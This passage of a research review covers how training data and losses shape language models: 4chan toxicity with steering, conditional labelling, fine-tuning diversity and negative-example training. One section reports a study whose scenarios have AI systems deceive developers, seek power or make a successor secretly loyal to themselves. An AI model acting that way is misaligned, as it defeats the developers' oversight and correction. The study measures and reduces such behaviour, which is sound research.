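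Li, Chen and colleagues tested this prediction in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained some models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, and others on the same text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with many abusive messages. The posts made up 5 to 25 per cent of the data. They ran the training twice for each mixture, with different random starts.

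The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic using a prompt instruction to be respectful, supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and steering. Steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes. The researchers fitted simple classifiers to find a direction in this activity that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushed the activity away from the toxic side.

The table compares models trained without 4chan and with 10 per cent of it. Perspective API rated their continuations from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text. Toxigen contains statements about 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished sentences that tend to draw out toxic continuations.

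| Correction | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

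Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic on both tests. With any of the corrections, it was less toxic than the model trained only on C4. The difference was small after supervised fine-tuning, which uses only positive examples, and much larger after preference training, which also includes rejected answers. On Toxigen, preference training lowered the score by 22 points in the model trained on 4chan and by less than 3 in the C4-only model.

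Strong steering raised the loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23 in the model trained with 4chan data and from 2.60 to 2.88 in the C4 model. Weak steering gives a fairer comparison. The weakly steered 4chan model scored 16.3 on Toxigen at a loss of 2.65, while the C4 model needed medium steering to reach 28.3, at a loss of 2.72.

Li and colleagues explain the result by how networks store concepts. A network usually has more concepts to represent than independent directions in its internal activity, so some concepts overlap, and steering one disturbs the others. In a very small artificial network, they found that features from a rare source overlapped more with other features than features from a common source did. In the larger models, adding 25 per cent 4chan data raised the average accuracy of toxicity classifiers by only about one percentage point, although more parts of the network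 reached high accuracy.

Adding more toxic text did not always help. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up about 10 per cent of the training data. It rose at higher proportions but stayed below that of the model trained only on C4. The best proportion may differ for larger models and other data. Even with strong steering, prompts optimised to draw out harmful answers still succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time against the model trained with 4chan, compared with 46 per cent against the C4 model.

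### Keeping bad text and labelling it

Conditional training is another way to keep unwanted text in the data. Developers label each text as good or bad and include the label in what the model reads. When they use the model, they put the good label in the prompt. Korbak and colleagues studied this in 2023 as a way to bring human preferences into pretraining.

Every labelled text is still a positive example, so training on an insult labelled "toxic" makes the insult more probable after that label rather than less probable everywhere. The model learns two distributions of text, and the label in the prompt determines which one it uses.

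In theory, training on labelled text and then prompting with the good label should give the same output as filtering. Suppose that 10 per cent of the text is toxic and that a classifier catches 90 per cent of it without mislabelling anything else. About 1.1 per cent of the text labelled "non-toxic" is then toxic, the same share that a filter using that classifier would leave. If both models fitted their data perfectly, the conditional model prompted with the good label would write the same text as a model trained on filtered data. Any benefit over filtering must come from what a real network learns by contrasting the two kinds of text.

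Li and colleagues compared two methods of labelling toxicity in training text, both proposed by Prabhumoye and colleagues in 2023. One adds a numerical toxicity score to each text, and the other adds a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. When the prompt included the non-toxic label, these models scored 22.0 and 19.0 on Toxigen, about half the score of the uncorrected C4 model. On RealToxicityPrompts, they scored 28.3 and 30.1, hardly better than that model's 31.2. A label may have less influence when the rest of the prompt strongly suggests a toxic continuation. Their loss on ordinary text was also higher, at 2.71 and 2.73, possibly because natural text does not contain such labels.

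### Text about AI misbehaviour

Labels can also be part of the text, as when a story describes a bad action and explains why someone rejected it. *Alignment Pretraining* tested texts of this kind about AI systems. It examined whether a model that has read many accounts of AI systems deceiving people or seeking power will behave the same way when it acts as an AI assistant.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove text about AI, which discarded about 9 per cent of the documents. For two others, they left the data unfiltered and added synthetic documents that made up about 1 per cent of the training tokens. In one set of documents, AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and in the other they behaved well.

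The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The first group of questions came from articles and podcasts, and the second came from textbooks. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in the first group only. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any fine-tuning.

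| Training data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Accounts of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Accounts of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding accounts of AI behaving well had a much greater effect than removing text about AI, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. A model trained with both changes performed about as well as one trained with only the added accounts, so the existing accounts of misbehaviour did little harm once the data contained enough good examples.

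The filter's blocklist covered general discussion of AI as well as hostile machines in fiction, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stories about misbehaviour. Random guessing would give 50 per cent on these questions, so the unfiltered model's 45 per cent may reflect weak preferences more than a learned habit of misbehaving. The model given extra accounts of misbehaviour did no worse than chance.

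In many of the good accounts, an AI system considers a harmful action, such as deceiving its developers, and decides against it. A model trained on these accounts learns what the harmful option looks like as well as which option to choose. The filtered model had seen few examples, good or bad, of AI systems in high-stakes situations.

Part of the effect persisted after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good accounts chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. The model trained on extra bad accounts also did better than the unfiltered model at this stage, which resembles the result with 4chan. However, adding bad accounts only near the end of pretraining left models worse after fine-tuning.

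Developers might not need to repeat pretraining to get most of the benefit. After fine-tuning, a model trained on the good accounts only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens made bad choices in 15.2 per cent of cases, compared with 13.2 per cent when the accounts were present throughout. The average score on seven general benchmarks fell from 49 per cent to 47 with the late addition and to 45 with the accounts present throughout. However, the good accounts did not prevent a model from becoming broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples. Choosing between two written actions is also much simpler than acting well over a long task, which these models were too weak to attempt.

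### Missing skills and unwanted tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, and the toxicity results fit that view. The model trained only on C4, which contains little toxic text, still scored 41.4 on Toxigen, so C4's filtering had not taught it to reliably avoid toxic continuations.

A model does not always need bad examples to learn to avoid something. Removing text about AI reduced bad choices even though no accounts of good behaviour were added. A model may also refuse a filtered subject simply because the words are unfamiliar, as Rathi and Radford suggested for medicine. But an insult or a plan to deceive someone mostly uses familiar words, so a model has to distinguish it from acceptable text on the same subject. The 4chan experiments suggest that this is easier to learn from examples of both.

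## Fine-tuning on approved answers: controlled tests and released models

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers its developers approved. Fine-tuned models often give less varied answers than people or pretrained models do. Likelihood training might make a model narrower than the approved answers, or those answers might already have been narrow. To tell which, researchers have to compare the model's output with the answers it was trained on, but most studies compare it with the pretrained model's output.

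### Counting how often two answers match

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared models with their training answers. They measured variety by the collision probability, the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible answers. If a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, its collision probability is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise, its collision probability is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Dividing 1 by the collision probability gives the effective number of answers, which is 2 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

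The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by the target distribution's. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than the target's, which is mode collapse. A ratio below 1 means they are too varied. A model with a ratio of 2 has half as many effective answers as the target.

A model can have a ratio of 1 without matching its target. For example, if people answer "yes" 90 per cent of the time and the model answers "no" 90 per cent of the time, the ratio is 1. Researchers therefore also need to measure whether the model gives each answer the right probability.

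### How an imperfect fit changes variety

Suppose that developers train the same model many times, each time on a new sample from the same target. The fitted probabilities will differ from run to run. Skobelev and colleagues show that the average collision ratio is

1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / (collision probability of the target).

- Variance measures how much the fitted probabilities differ between runs, added up over all the answers. It is never negative.
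- Bias is the average fitted probability of an answer minus its target probability. Squaring the bias of each answer and adding the squares gives a second term that is never negative.
- Alignment is twice the sum of each answer's bias multiplied by its target probability. It is negative when the fits tend to give common answers too little probability.

The table shows two cases, each with only two possible answers. In the 50/50 case, half the fits give 70/30 and the other half give 30/70. In the 90/10 case, every fit gives 70/30.

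| | Target 50/50 | Target 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision probability of the target | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Variance | 0.08 | 0 |
| Squared bias | 0 | 0.08 |
| Alignment | 0 | −0.32 |
| Collision probability of each fit | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Collision ratio | 1.16 | 0.71 |

The fits to the 50/50 target are right on average, but each is too narrow. A small sample can cause this by making one answer look more common than it is. The fits to the 90/10 target are too varied because they have not moved far enough towards the common answer.

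Likelihood training can therefore make a model's output too narrow or too varied. But two of the three terms can only narrow the output, and random errors that cancel out on average always narrow it. Only a systematic error, such as giving common answers too little probability, can make a model too varied on average.

### A limit on the error

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. Likelihood training lowers this divergence.

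The proof treats two independent answers as a single draw of a pair. The probability that the answers match can differ between model and target by at most the total variation distance between their distributions over pairs, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. That divergence is twice the divergence for one answer, so the bound is the square root of the one-answer divergence. The same argument works if a similarity score between 0 and 1 replaces exact matches.

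For the 70/30 fit to a 90/10 target, the KL divergence is 0.116 nats, so the collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.34. They actually differ by 0.24. To guarantee a difference below 0.01, the divergence would have to be below 0.0001 nats.

The bound is of little use for long answers, because the divergence adds up over tokens. If a model's average divergence is 0.01 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a total divergence of 2 nats. The bound is then 1.41, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The theorem shows that a nearly perfect fit must have nearly the right variety, but experiments are needed to find out how much data such a fit requires.

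### Artificial languages with known probabilities

Skobelev and colleagues first used two artificial languages whose target distributions they could calculate exactly. For each language, they trained 10,000 small models, 100 at each of 100 training-set sizes.

For one language, the models started with random parameters and spread their probability widely, with an average collision ratio of 0.24. They were still too varied after training on the smallest sets, but too narrow after training on sets of most other sizes. For the other language, the researchers first trained the models to favour 32 common tokens. This gave a starting ratio of 5.24, which was still about 4.5 after 500 training sequences. In both languages, larger training sets eventually moved the models' variety towards the target.

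Variance and squared bias caused most of the narrowness in both languages. In the second language, alignment never accounted for more than 31 per cent of the excess. Likelihood training can make a model too broad or too narrow, but limited data often made these models too narrow. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the starting distribution, because the two set-ups also differed in vocabulary, model size and type of language.

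### Survey answers

The second experiment used two US opinion surveys, the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES), and the World Values Survey (WVS), which covers many countries. Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex and education, then asked a survey question with lettered options. One question was whether the person favours or opposes the death penalty for murder. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on real people's answers. They then compared each model's probabilities for the options with the answers of at least 60 respondents who fitted the same description.

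The table gives the median collision ratio over all combinations of question and group, before and after fine-tuning on the largest set of answers.

| Model | GSS before | GSS after | WVS before | WVS after | ANES before | ANES after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 1.00 | 2.42 | 1.00 | 2.05 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.00 | 2.02 | 1.01 | 1.77 | 1.01 |
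| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 1.01 | 2.92 | 1.01 | 2.53 | 1.01 |

Three of the models were initially much narrower than the people they were meant to imitate, and fine-tuning removed almost all of the difference. The largest sets contained between 1.5 and 4.7 million answers, but with early stopping, more than about 3,000 examples were enough to bring every median within 10 per cent of 1.

Fine-tuning on very small sets could make the ratio worse. On the GSS, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to as high as 2.22 after fine-tuning on a small sample, but fell again with larger samples.

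Before fine-tuning, that model had the right amount of variety on the GSS but often favoured the wrong answers, so the ratio is not enough on its own. In every combination of model and survey, matching a typical group would have meant moving at least 32 per cent of the probability to other options before fine-tuning, and between 6 and 11 per cent after fine-tuning on the largest sets. The models had therefore learned which answers people give as well as how much people disagree.

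The human answers in the table include some that the models were trained on. When Skobelev and colleagues used only respondents left out of training, the final median ratios were slightly higher, between 1.01 and 1.08.

The test was still easy in that the questions and groups were the same in training and testing, and the training data contained many people's answers to each question. Fine-tuning sets for chatbots often contain only one answer to each prompt, so a model trained on them has to learn from other prompts how varied its answers should be.

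### Programs that solve the same problem

The approved answers in the third experiment were computer programs from CodeNet, a collection of solutions that people submitted to programming contests. The researchers used only the roughly 1.8 million Python programs that the contest's judging system had accepted.

Two long programs are almost never identical, so the researchers scored their similarity. They converted each program into a tree of its structure, ignoring variable names, and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Each model wrote 32 programs for each problem. The table compares median ratios on the same problems before and after fine-tuning on the full set.

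| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 |

Fine-tuning made the Qwen models' output less varied and the Gemma models' output more varied, and it brought the output of all four models closer to the human programs. This suggests that likelihood training on approved answers does not always narrow output.

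The measure covers only programs that Python could read, which made up 13.5 per cent of Qwen3.5-4B's output before fine-tuning and 89.7 per cent afterwards. The models also ran with different default settings, so differences between them may not reflect their training. More importantly, the researchers did not check whether the models' programs solved the problems, so a model could match the variety of the accepted programs partly by writing varied but wrong ones.

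### What happened to variety in Olmo 3

Released models have usually been through several stages of training, and few developers publish the model at each stage. The Allen Institute for AI did so for Olmo 3. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety in 13 versions of the model with 7 billion parameters. The versions belong to three lines that start from the same pretrained model:

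- Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- Instruct models answer directly. Developers made them by fine-tuning the Think model again, on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no supervised fine-tuning or preference training.

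The researchers had each model write 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries and stories. They used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the average distance between answers to the same prompt. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's score.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
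|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think models lost 62 per cent of their variety during supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages changed it little. The Instruct models lost much of theirs in preference training, where their variety score on one set of news summaries, for example, fell from 0.282 to 0.083.

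The Instruct line's 38 per cent loss of variety is measured against the pretrained model, but its fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already lost 62 per cent. The second round of supervised fine-tuning therefore raised variety from 38 to 62 per cent of the original level. Both rounds were supervised fine-tuning, so the method alone cannot explain why the first reduced variety so much.

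The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety but were much less reliable than the final Think and Instruct models. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, on the first attempt, while the Think model solved 93 per cent and the Instruct model solved 80 per cent.

The size of the loss of variety also depends on the measure. On story prompts, the Think model's stories became more similar in meaning, with the variety score falling from 0.54 to 0.20, but more varied in wording, with that score rising from 0.23 to 0.80. A language model acting as judge still preferred them to the pretrained model's stories in more than 97 per cent of comparisons.

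Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models' answers were similar because the models wrote out their reasoning. They made these models answer directly and concluded that this did not restore variety. That is true for most of the tasks, but by their own scores, variety increased greatly on all three summary tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's score doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the pretrained model's 0.353. The summaries also became worse, so some of the added variety may consist of mistakes.

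### Fewer wrong answers and more similar right ones

A model that makes fewer mistakes usually gives less varied answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements using only right answers. The table compares the pretrained model with the final Instruct model on four tasks. The last column divides the drop in variety among right answers by the drop among all answers.

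| Task | All answers, pretrained | All answers, Instruct | Right answers, pretrained | Right answers, Instruct | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
| Programming functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

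On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost variety came from wrong programs, but this result is uncertain because the pretrained model rarely solved those problems, which left few correct programs to compare. On IFEval, correct answers lost almost as much variety as answers overall. The paper's text gives somewhat different percentages, with 38 per cent for MBPP.

A model's answers can become less varied without its coverage falling. The final Instruct model had fewer ways of reaching the answer than the pretrained model but solved at least as many problems. With 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 95.2 per cent of the GSM8K questions at least once, compared with 94.8 per cent for the pretrained model. On a set of algebra problems, it solved 81.2 per cent, compared with 75.6 per cent.

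Asking a model several times helps less when its answers are similar. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the pretrained model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56 to 80 per cent, but the Think model's by only 0.4 points. The Think model had less room to improve, so a fairer comparison is between two models that both solved about 49 per cent of the algebra problems on the first attempt. An RL-Zero model gained 15 points from taking the most common answer. The Think model, made to answer without reasoning, gained 7, and its right answers were about half as varied as the RL-Zero model's.

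### Matching a narrow target

The results for Olmo 3 may seem to contradict those of Skobelev and colleagues because the two studies use different reference points. Skobelev and colleagues compared each model with the answers it was trained to imitate, while Karouzos and colleagues compared each model with the pretrained model it came from.

Suppose a pretrained model solves a type of problem in ten equally common ways, so its collision probability is 0.1. Developers then fine-tune it on solutions from two teacher models, each of which always uses a single method of its own. If the fine-tuned model matches this data exactly, it uses the two methods equally often and has a collision probability of 0.5. Its effective number of methods has fallen by 80 per cent, from ten to two. But its collision ratio is 1, because the loss occurred when the developers chose the teachers.

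Karouzos and colleagues give a similar explanation for the Think models. They argue that two teachers with related training cover a small part of the possible answers, and that likelihood training reproduces this narrow mixture. Answers became more varied when the Instruct line moved to more sources, which supports their view.

The released models cannot confirm this because they differ in several ways at once. The Instruct data came from more sources, but it also covered different tasks and left out the written reasoning. Instruct training started from an already fine-tuned model, and the two lines used different preference data. The RL-Zero line skipped two stages, so it doesn't show which of them would have caused a loss. A cleaner test would train copies of one pretrained model on the same prompts, with answers from one, two or many teachers.

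The study also did not measure how varied the teachers' own answers were, so nobody can calculate a collision ratio from its results. Even if it had, the sampling temperature would complicate the comparison. All the models generated answers at a temperature of 0.6, which turns probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent into about 80 and 20, so even a model that had learned its training distribution perfectly would give less varied answers than that distribution.

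### Claims that fine-tuning misses its target

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, argue that the training loss itself, cross-entropy, reduces variety because the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. Afterward, all six gave more similar answers to short writing prompts, and five wrote more similar short stories. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which had already been through later stages of training and gave less varied answers than the others to begin with.

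These results confirm that fine-tuning on such data often narrows a model. The comparison was with the models before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether they became narrower than the Alpaca answers. Matching those answers may involve forgetting other ways of answering. If a developer wants the model to keep those other ways, the approved answers don't fully describe what the developer wants.

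Rosmine (2026) presents a more direct challenge in *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, published on a personal website. Rosmine fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 185,000 cleaned web pages and compared the models' writing with human text. The table gives two of the measurements at different temperatures.

| Source of text | Three sentences in a row start with the same word | Contains non-English characters |
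|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 17.4% | 0.1% |
| Model, temperature 0.7 | 53.3% | 1% |
| Model, temperature 0.9 | 29.9% | 9.1% |
| Model, temperature 1.0 | 16.3% | 36.5% |

Rosmine concludes that supervised fine-tuning fails to match its training data, and the table supports this, but how it fails depends on the temperature. At 0.7 the model repeats itself far more than people do. At 1.0, where the program samples from the model's unaltered probabilities, repetition is close to the human level, but the model produces stray characters that almost never occur in the data. Likelihood training penalizes a model only slightly for giving such text a small probability, and small errors accumulate over a long passage. If each token has a 0.045 per cent chance of being an error, about 36 per cent of 1,000-token texts will contain at least one. Lowering the temperature suppresses these errors but makes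 the writing repetitive.

Training on the full set brought no consistent improvement over training on half of it, which is harder to reconcile with the survey experiment. Rosmine suggests that the pages resembled text the models had already seen in pretraining, so they had little left to learn except the format.

The experiment deserves less weight than a study that others can check. Its author is developing a rival training method and offering it as a service but keeps the algorithm secret, so outsiders cannot test the claim that the method matches human writing better. The measurements of ordinary fine-tuning are easier to repeat, but they cover only one family of models, which had already been through other training.

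### Training losses that preserve variety

Several groups have changed the fine-tuning loss to keep answers varied. Klypa and Cherednichenko compared cross-entropy with four alternatives:

- Focal loss multiplies the loss at each token by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With γ = 2, the multiplier is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.81 for one with a probability of 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on tokens that the model does not yet predict well.
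- GEM, which another group proposed in 2024, discourages the model from becoming too confident. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that it has the same gradient as cross-entropy applied to a sharpened version of the model's probabilities.
- TOFU, their own method, combines GEM with the weighting from focal loss.
- λ-PR ignores tokens that the model already predicts with high probability and gives less weight to very improbable ones.

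The table shows results for a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters on short writing prompts. Self-BLEU measures how many words and phrases the answers to one prompt share, so a lower score means more variety. A language model rated quality from 0 to 5.

| Training | Self-BLEU | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 27.7 | 4.1 |
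| TOFU | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 2.9 | 2.0 |

Focal loss, GEM and TOFU kept much of the variety with slightly lower quality, while λ-PR produced very varied but poor answers. Klypa and Cherednichenko take the success of focal loss as evidence that cross-entropy gives too little weight to rare patterns. This evidence is weak, because a loss that reduces the model's confidence would make answers more varied whether or not the original model was too narrow.

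These losses also have a different target from likelihood training. GEM reaches its minimum when the model's sharpened probabilities match the data, so the model's own probabilities are flatter than the data. At GEM's temperature of 0.5, a model that perfectly fit answers split 90/10 would itself split them 75/25, and its collision ratio of 0.76 would mean it was too varied. In practice, fine-tuning stops well before this point, and the flatter target may offset the narrowing caused by limited data. With plentiful data, the flatter target would introduce an error that cross-entropy does not have.

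More varied answers can help a model solve problems when it has several attempts. With TOFU, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 38.6 per cent of a set of university-level science and mathematics questions at least once, up from 30.9 per cent, while its average success rate on a single attempt hardly changed. On GSM8K, the share solved at least once rose from 81.7 to 88.0 per cent, but the single-attempt rate, which matters more when users see only one answer, fell from 60.1 to 46.8 per cent.

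The added variety has to consist of valid alternatives. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a simpler method, rewarding the model for spreading its probability more evenly at every token, made individual tokens less predictable but did not increase the share of problems solved within 32 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning provides no signal about whether an unfamiliar token begins another valid solution or a mistake.

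Newer methods therefore encourage variety only at selected tokens, usually where several continuations seem plausible. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) did this before reinforcement learning on mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the average score on eight tests was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, by 2.06 points for one model and 1.20 for another. These methods still rely on the model's own probabilities to identify where alternatives are acceptable.

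## Experiments that add negative examples

Unlike the losses that preserve variety in fine-tuning, negative examples directly signal that a particular output is wrong. Researchers use them in four main ways: they lower a wrong token's probability directly, contrast the wrong token with a better one, compare the likelihoods that two models assign, or give wrong answers a negative reward in reinforcement learning.

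### Lowering the probability of a wrong token

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, added a second term to the usual loss. For a token c marked as negative, the unlikelihood loss is

−ln(1 − p(c)),

which is close to zero when the model gives c almost no probability and grows without limit as p(c) approaches 1. They wanted to reduce repetition. When their model always chose the most likely token, 43 per cent of its short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5 per cent in human text. Their negatives were words that had already appeared in the passage, so nobody had to label anything.

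One training step lowers the score of the negative token c by p(c). It raises the score of every other token i by p(i) × p(c)/(1 − p(c)), so more likely tokens gain more. The table uses the earlier example, in which a model must continue "She drank a cup of". It compares the effect of a step of size one when "tea" is a positive example and when "Tuesday" is a negative one. The last column shows CRINGE, a contrastive method.

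| Next token | Before | Likelihood, "tea" positive | Unlikelihood, "Tuesday" negative | CRINGE, "Tuesday" against "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.538 | 0.596 |
| coffee | 0.300 | 0.184 | 0.307 | 0.269 |
| Tuesday | 0.200 | 0.135 | 0.155 | 0.135 |

Unlikelihood lowers only the probability of the wrong token, "Tuesday". The positive example lowers that probability slightly more, but it also reduces the probability of "coffee", a valid continuation, by more than a third.

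Adolphs and colleagues designed CRINGE for cases where a token is marked as wrong but no correction is given. The training program samples a replacement from the model's other top predictions. If the replacement has score s⁺ and the negative token has score s⁻, the loss is ln(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺)). The loss depends only on these two scores, but the probabilities of other tokens can still change because all the probabilities must sum to one. The method assumes that the model's top predictions are reasonable, since it promotes one of them.

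"The CRINGE Loss: Learning What Language Not to Model" tested two ways of training on negative examples, unlikelihood and CRINGE, on a chatbot with 400 million parameters. Before this training, 59.4 per cent of the chatbot's replies to toxic messages were safe. Unlikelihood raised this to 86.7 per cent and CRINGE to 94.5 per cent. A second version of CRINGE, which also trained the chatbot on its own replies after a classifier had labelled them, reached 99.9 per cent. The same classifier scored the final test, which favours this version, although a separate toxicity classifier also rated it highly. The results do not isolate the effect of the negative examples, because the paper compared these models with the original chatbot and not with one fine-tuned on the positive examples alone.

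### Where the lost probability goes

Neither loss specifies which outputs should replace the wrong one. Suppose the model instead gives "Wednesday" a probability of 0.7, "Tuesday" 0.2 and "tea", the only valid word, 0.1, and a developer marks only "Tuesday" as wrong. One unlikelihood step lowers "Tuesday" to 0.15, but it also lowers "tea" to 0.09 and raises "Wednesday" to 0.76. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it is stronger when the penalised output was already unlikely.

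Preference training has a similar problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, trains a model to widen the gap between the log probabilities of the accepted and rejected answers. If training lowers the accepted answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected answer's from 0.10 to 0.01, the loss improves because the accepted answer is now five times as likely as the rejected one. But 0.14 of the total probability has moved to answers that nobody judged.

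*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the accepted answer's probability. This is harmless if the probability goes to equally good answers. But in tests with one-word answers, when the accepted and rejected words had similar meanings, the words that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the accepted one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that accepted and rejected answers both became less likely on test data too, so the effect is not confined to the training pairs.

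In *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) set the wrong token's probability to zero, scale up the other probabilities so that their ratios stay the same, and train the model to match the result. In the first example, the target is 0.625 for "tea" and 0.375 for "coffee".

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a model with 220 million parameters that replied to online comments. The table compares versions that cut toxicity by at least 75 per cent. BLEU measures how closely the new replies match the originals, and the last column counts stray question marks, a sign of broken text.

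| Training | Toxic replies | BLEU | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.2% | 100 | 4 |
| Unlikelihood | 1.7% | 37.1 | 1,122 |
| Targeted, best match to originals | 1.9% | 61.1 | 3 |

The advantage was smaller for false statements in summaries. Only one of the five targeted variants achieved the same reduction there, and its summaries were no closer to the originals than those from unlikelihood, though they had fewer broken passages. The method also needs labels on individual tokens, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it may make similar bad words more common if nobody has flagged them.

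### Choosing between answers

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, separated positive and negative examples so that they could vary the number of each. They trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, on the same base model: a positive adapter on questions with correct answers and a negative adapter on questions with wrong answers. Both used ordinary likelihood training, so the negative adapter learned to make wrong answers more probable. To answer a test question, they subtracted each option's log likelihood under the negative adapter from its log likelihood under the positive one and chose the option with the highest result.

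One of their questions is which substance is a compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the positive adapter gives "salt water" a log likelihood of −2.0 and the correct answer, "table salt", −2.1. On its own, it would wrongly choose "salt water". If the negative adapter gives them −1.2 and −2.4, subtracting these scores from the positive adapter's leaves −0.8 for "salt water" and 0.3 for "table salt", so the combined model chooses "table salt".

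The main test was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with 6,615 for training and 1,172 for testing. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the ending that best continues a description. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Model and test | Before | Positives only | Negative adapter added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ARC | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, ARC | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 |
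| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, ARC | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Mistral 7B, HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, HellaSwag | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

Plain fine-tuning of the first Mistral model on ARC improved accuracy by less than one percentage point on average for each doubling of the positive examples. The negative adapter's gain came suddenly, between 64 and 256 examples. Going from 64 to 128 negative examples took only eight training updates and added nearly 15 points. Replacing the positive adapter with the untrained base model gave a similar curve, so the positive examples contributed little.

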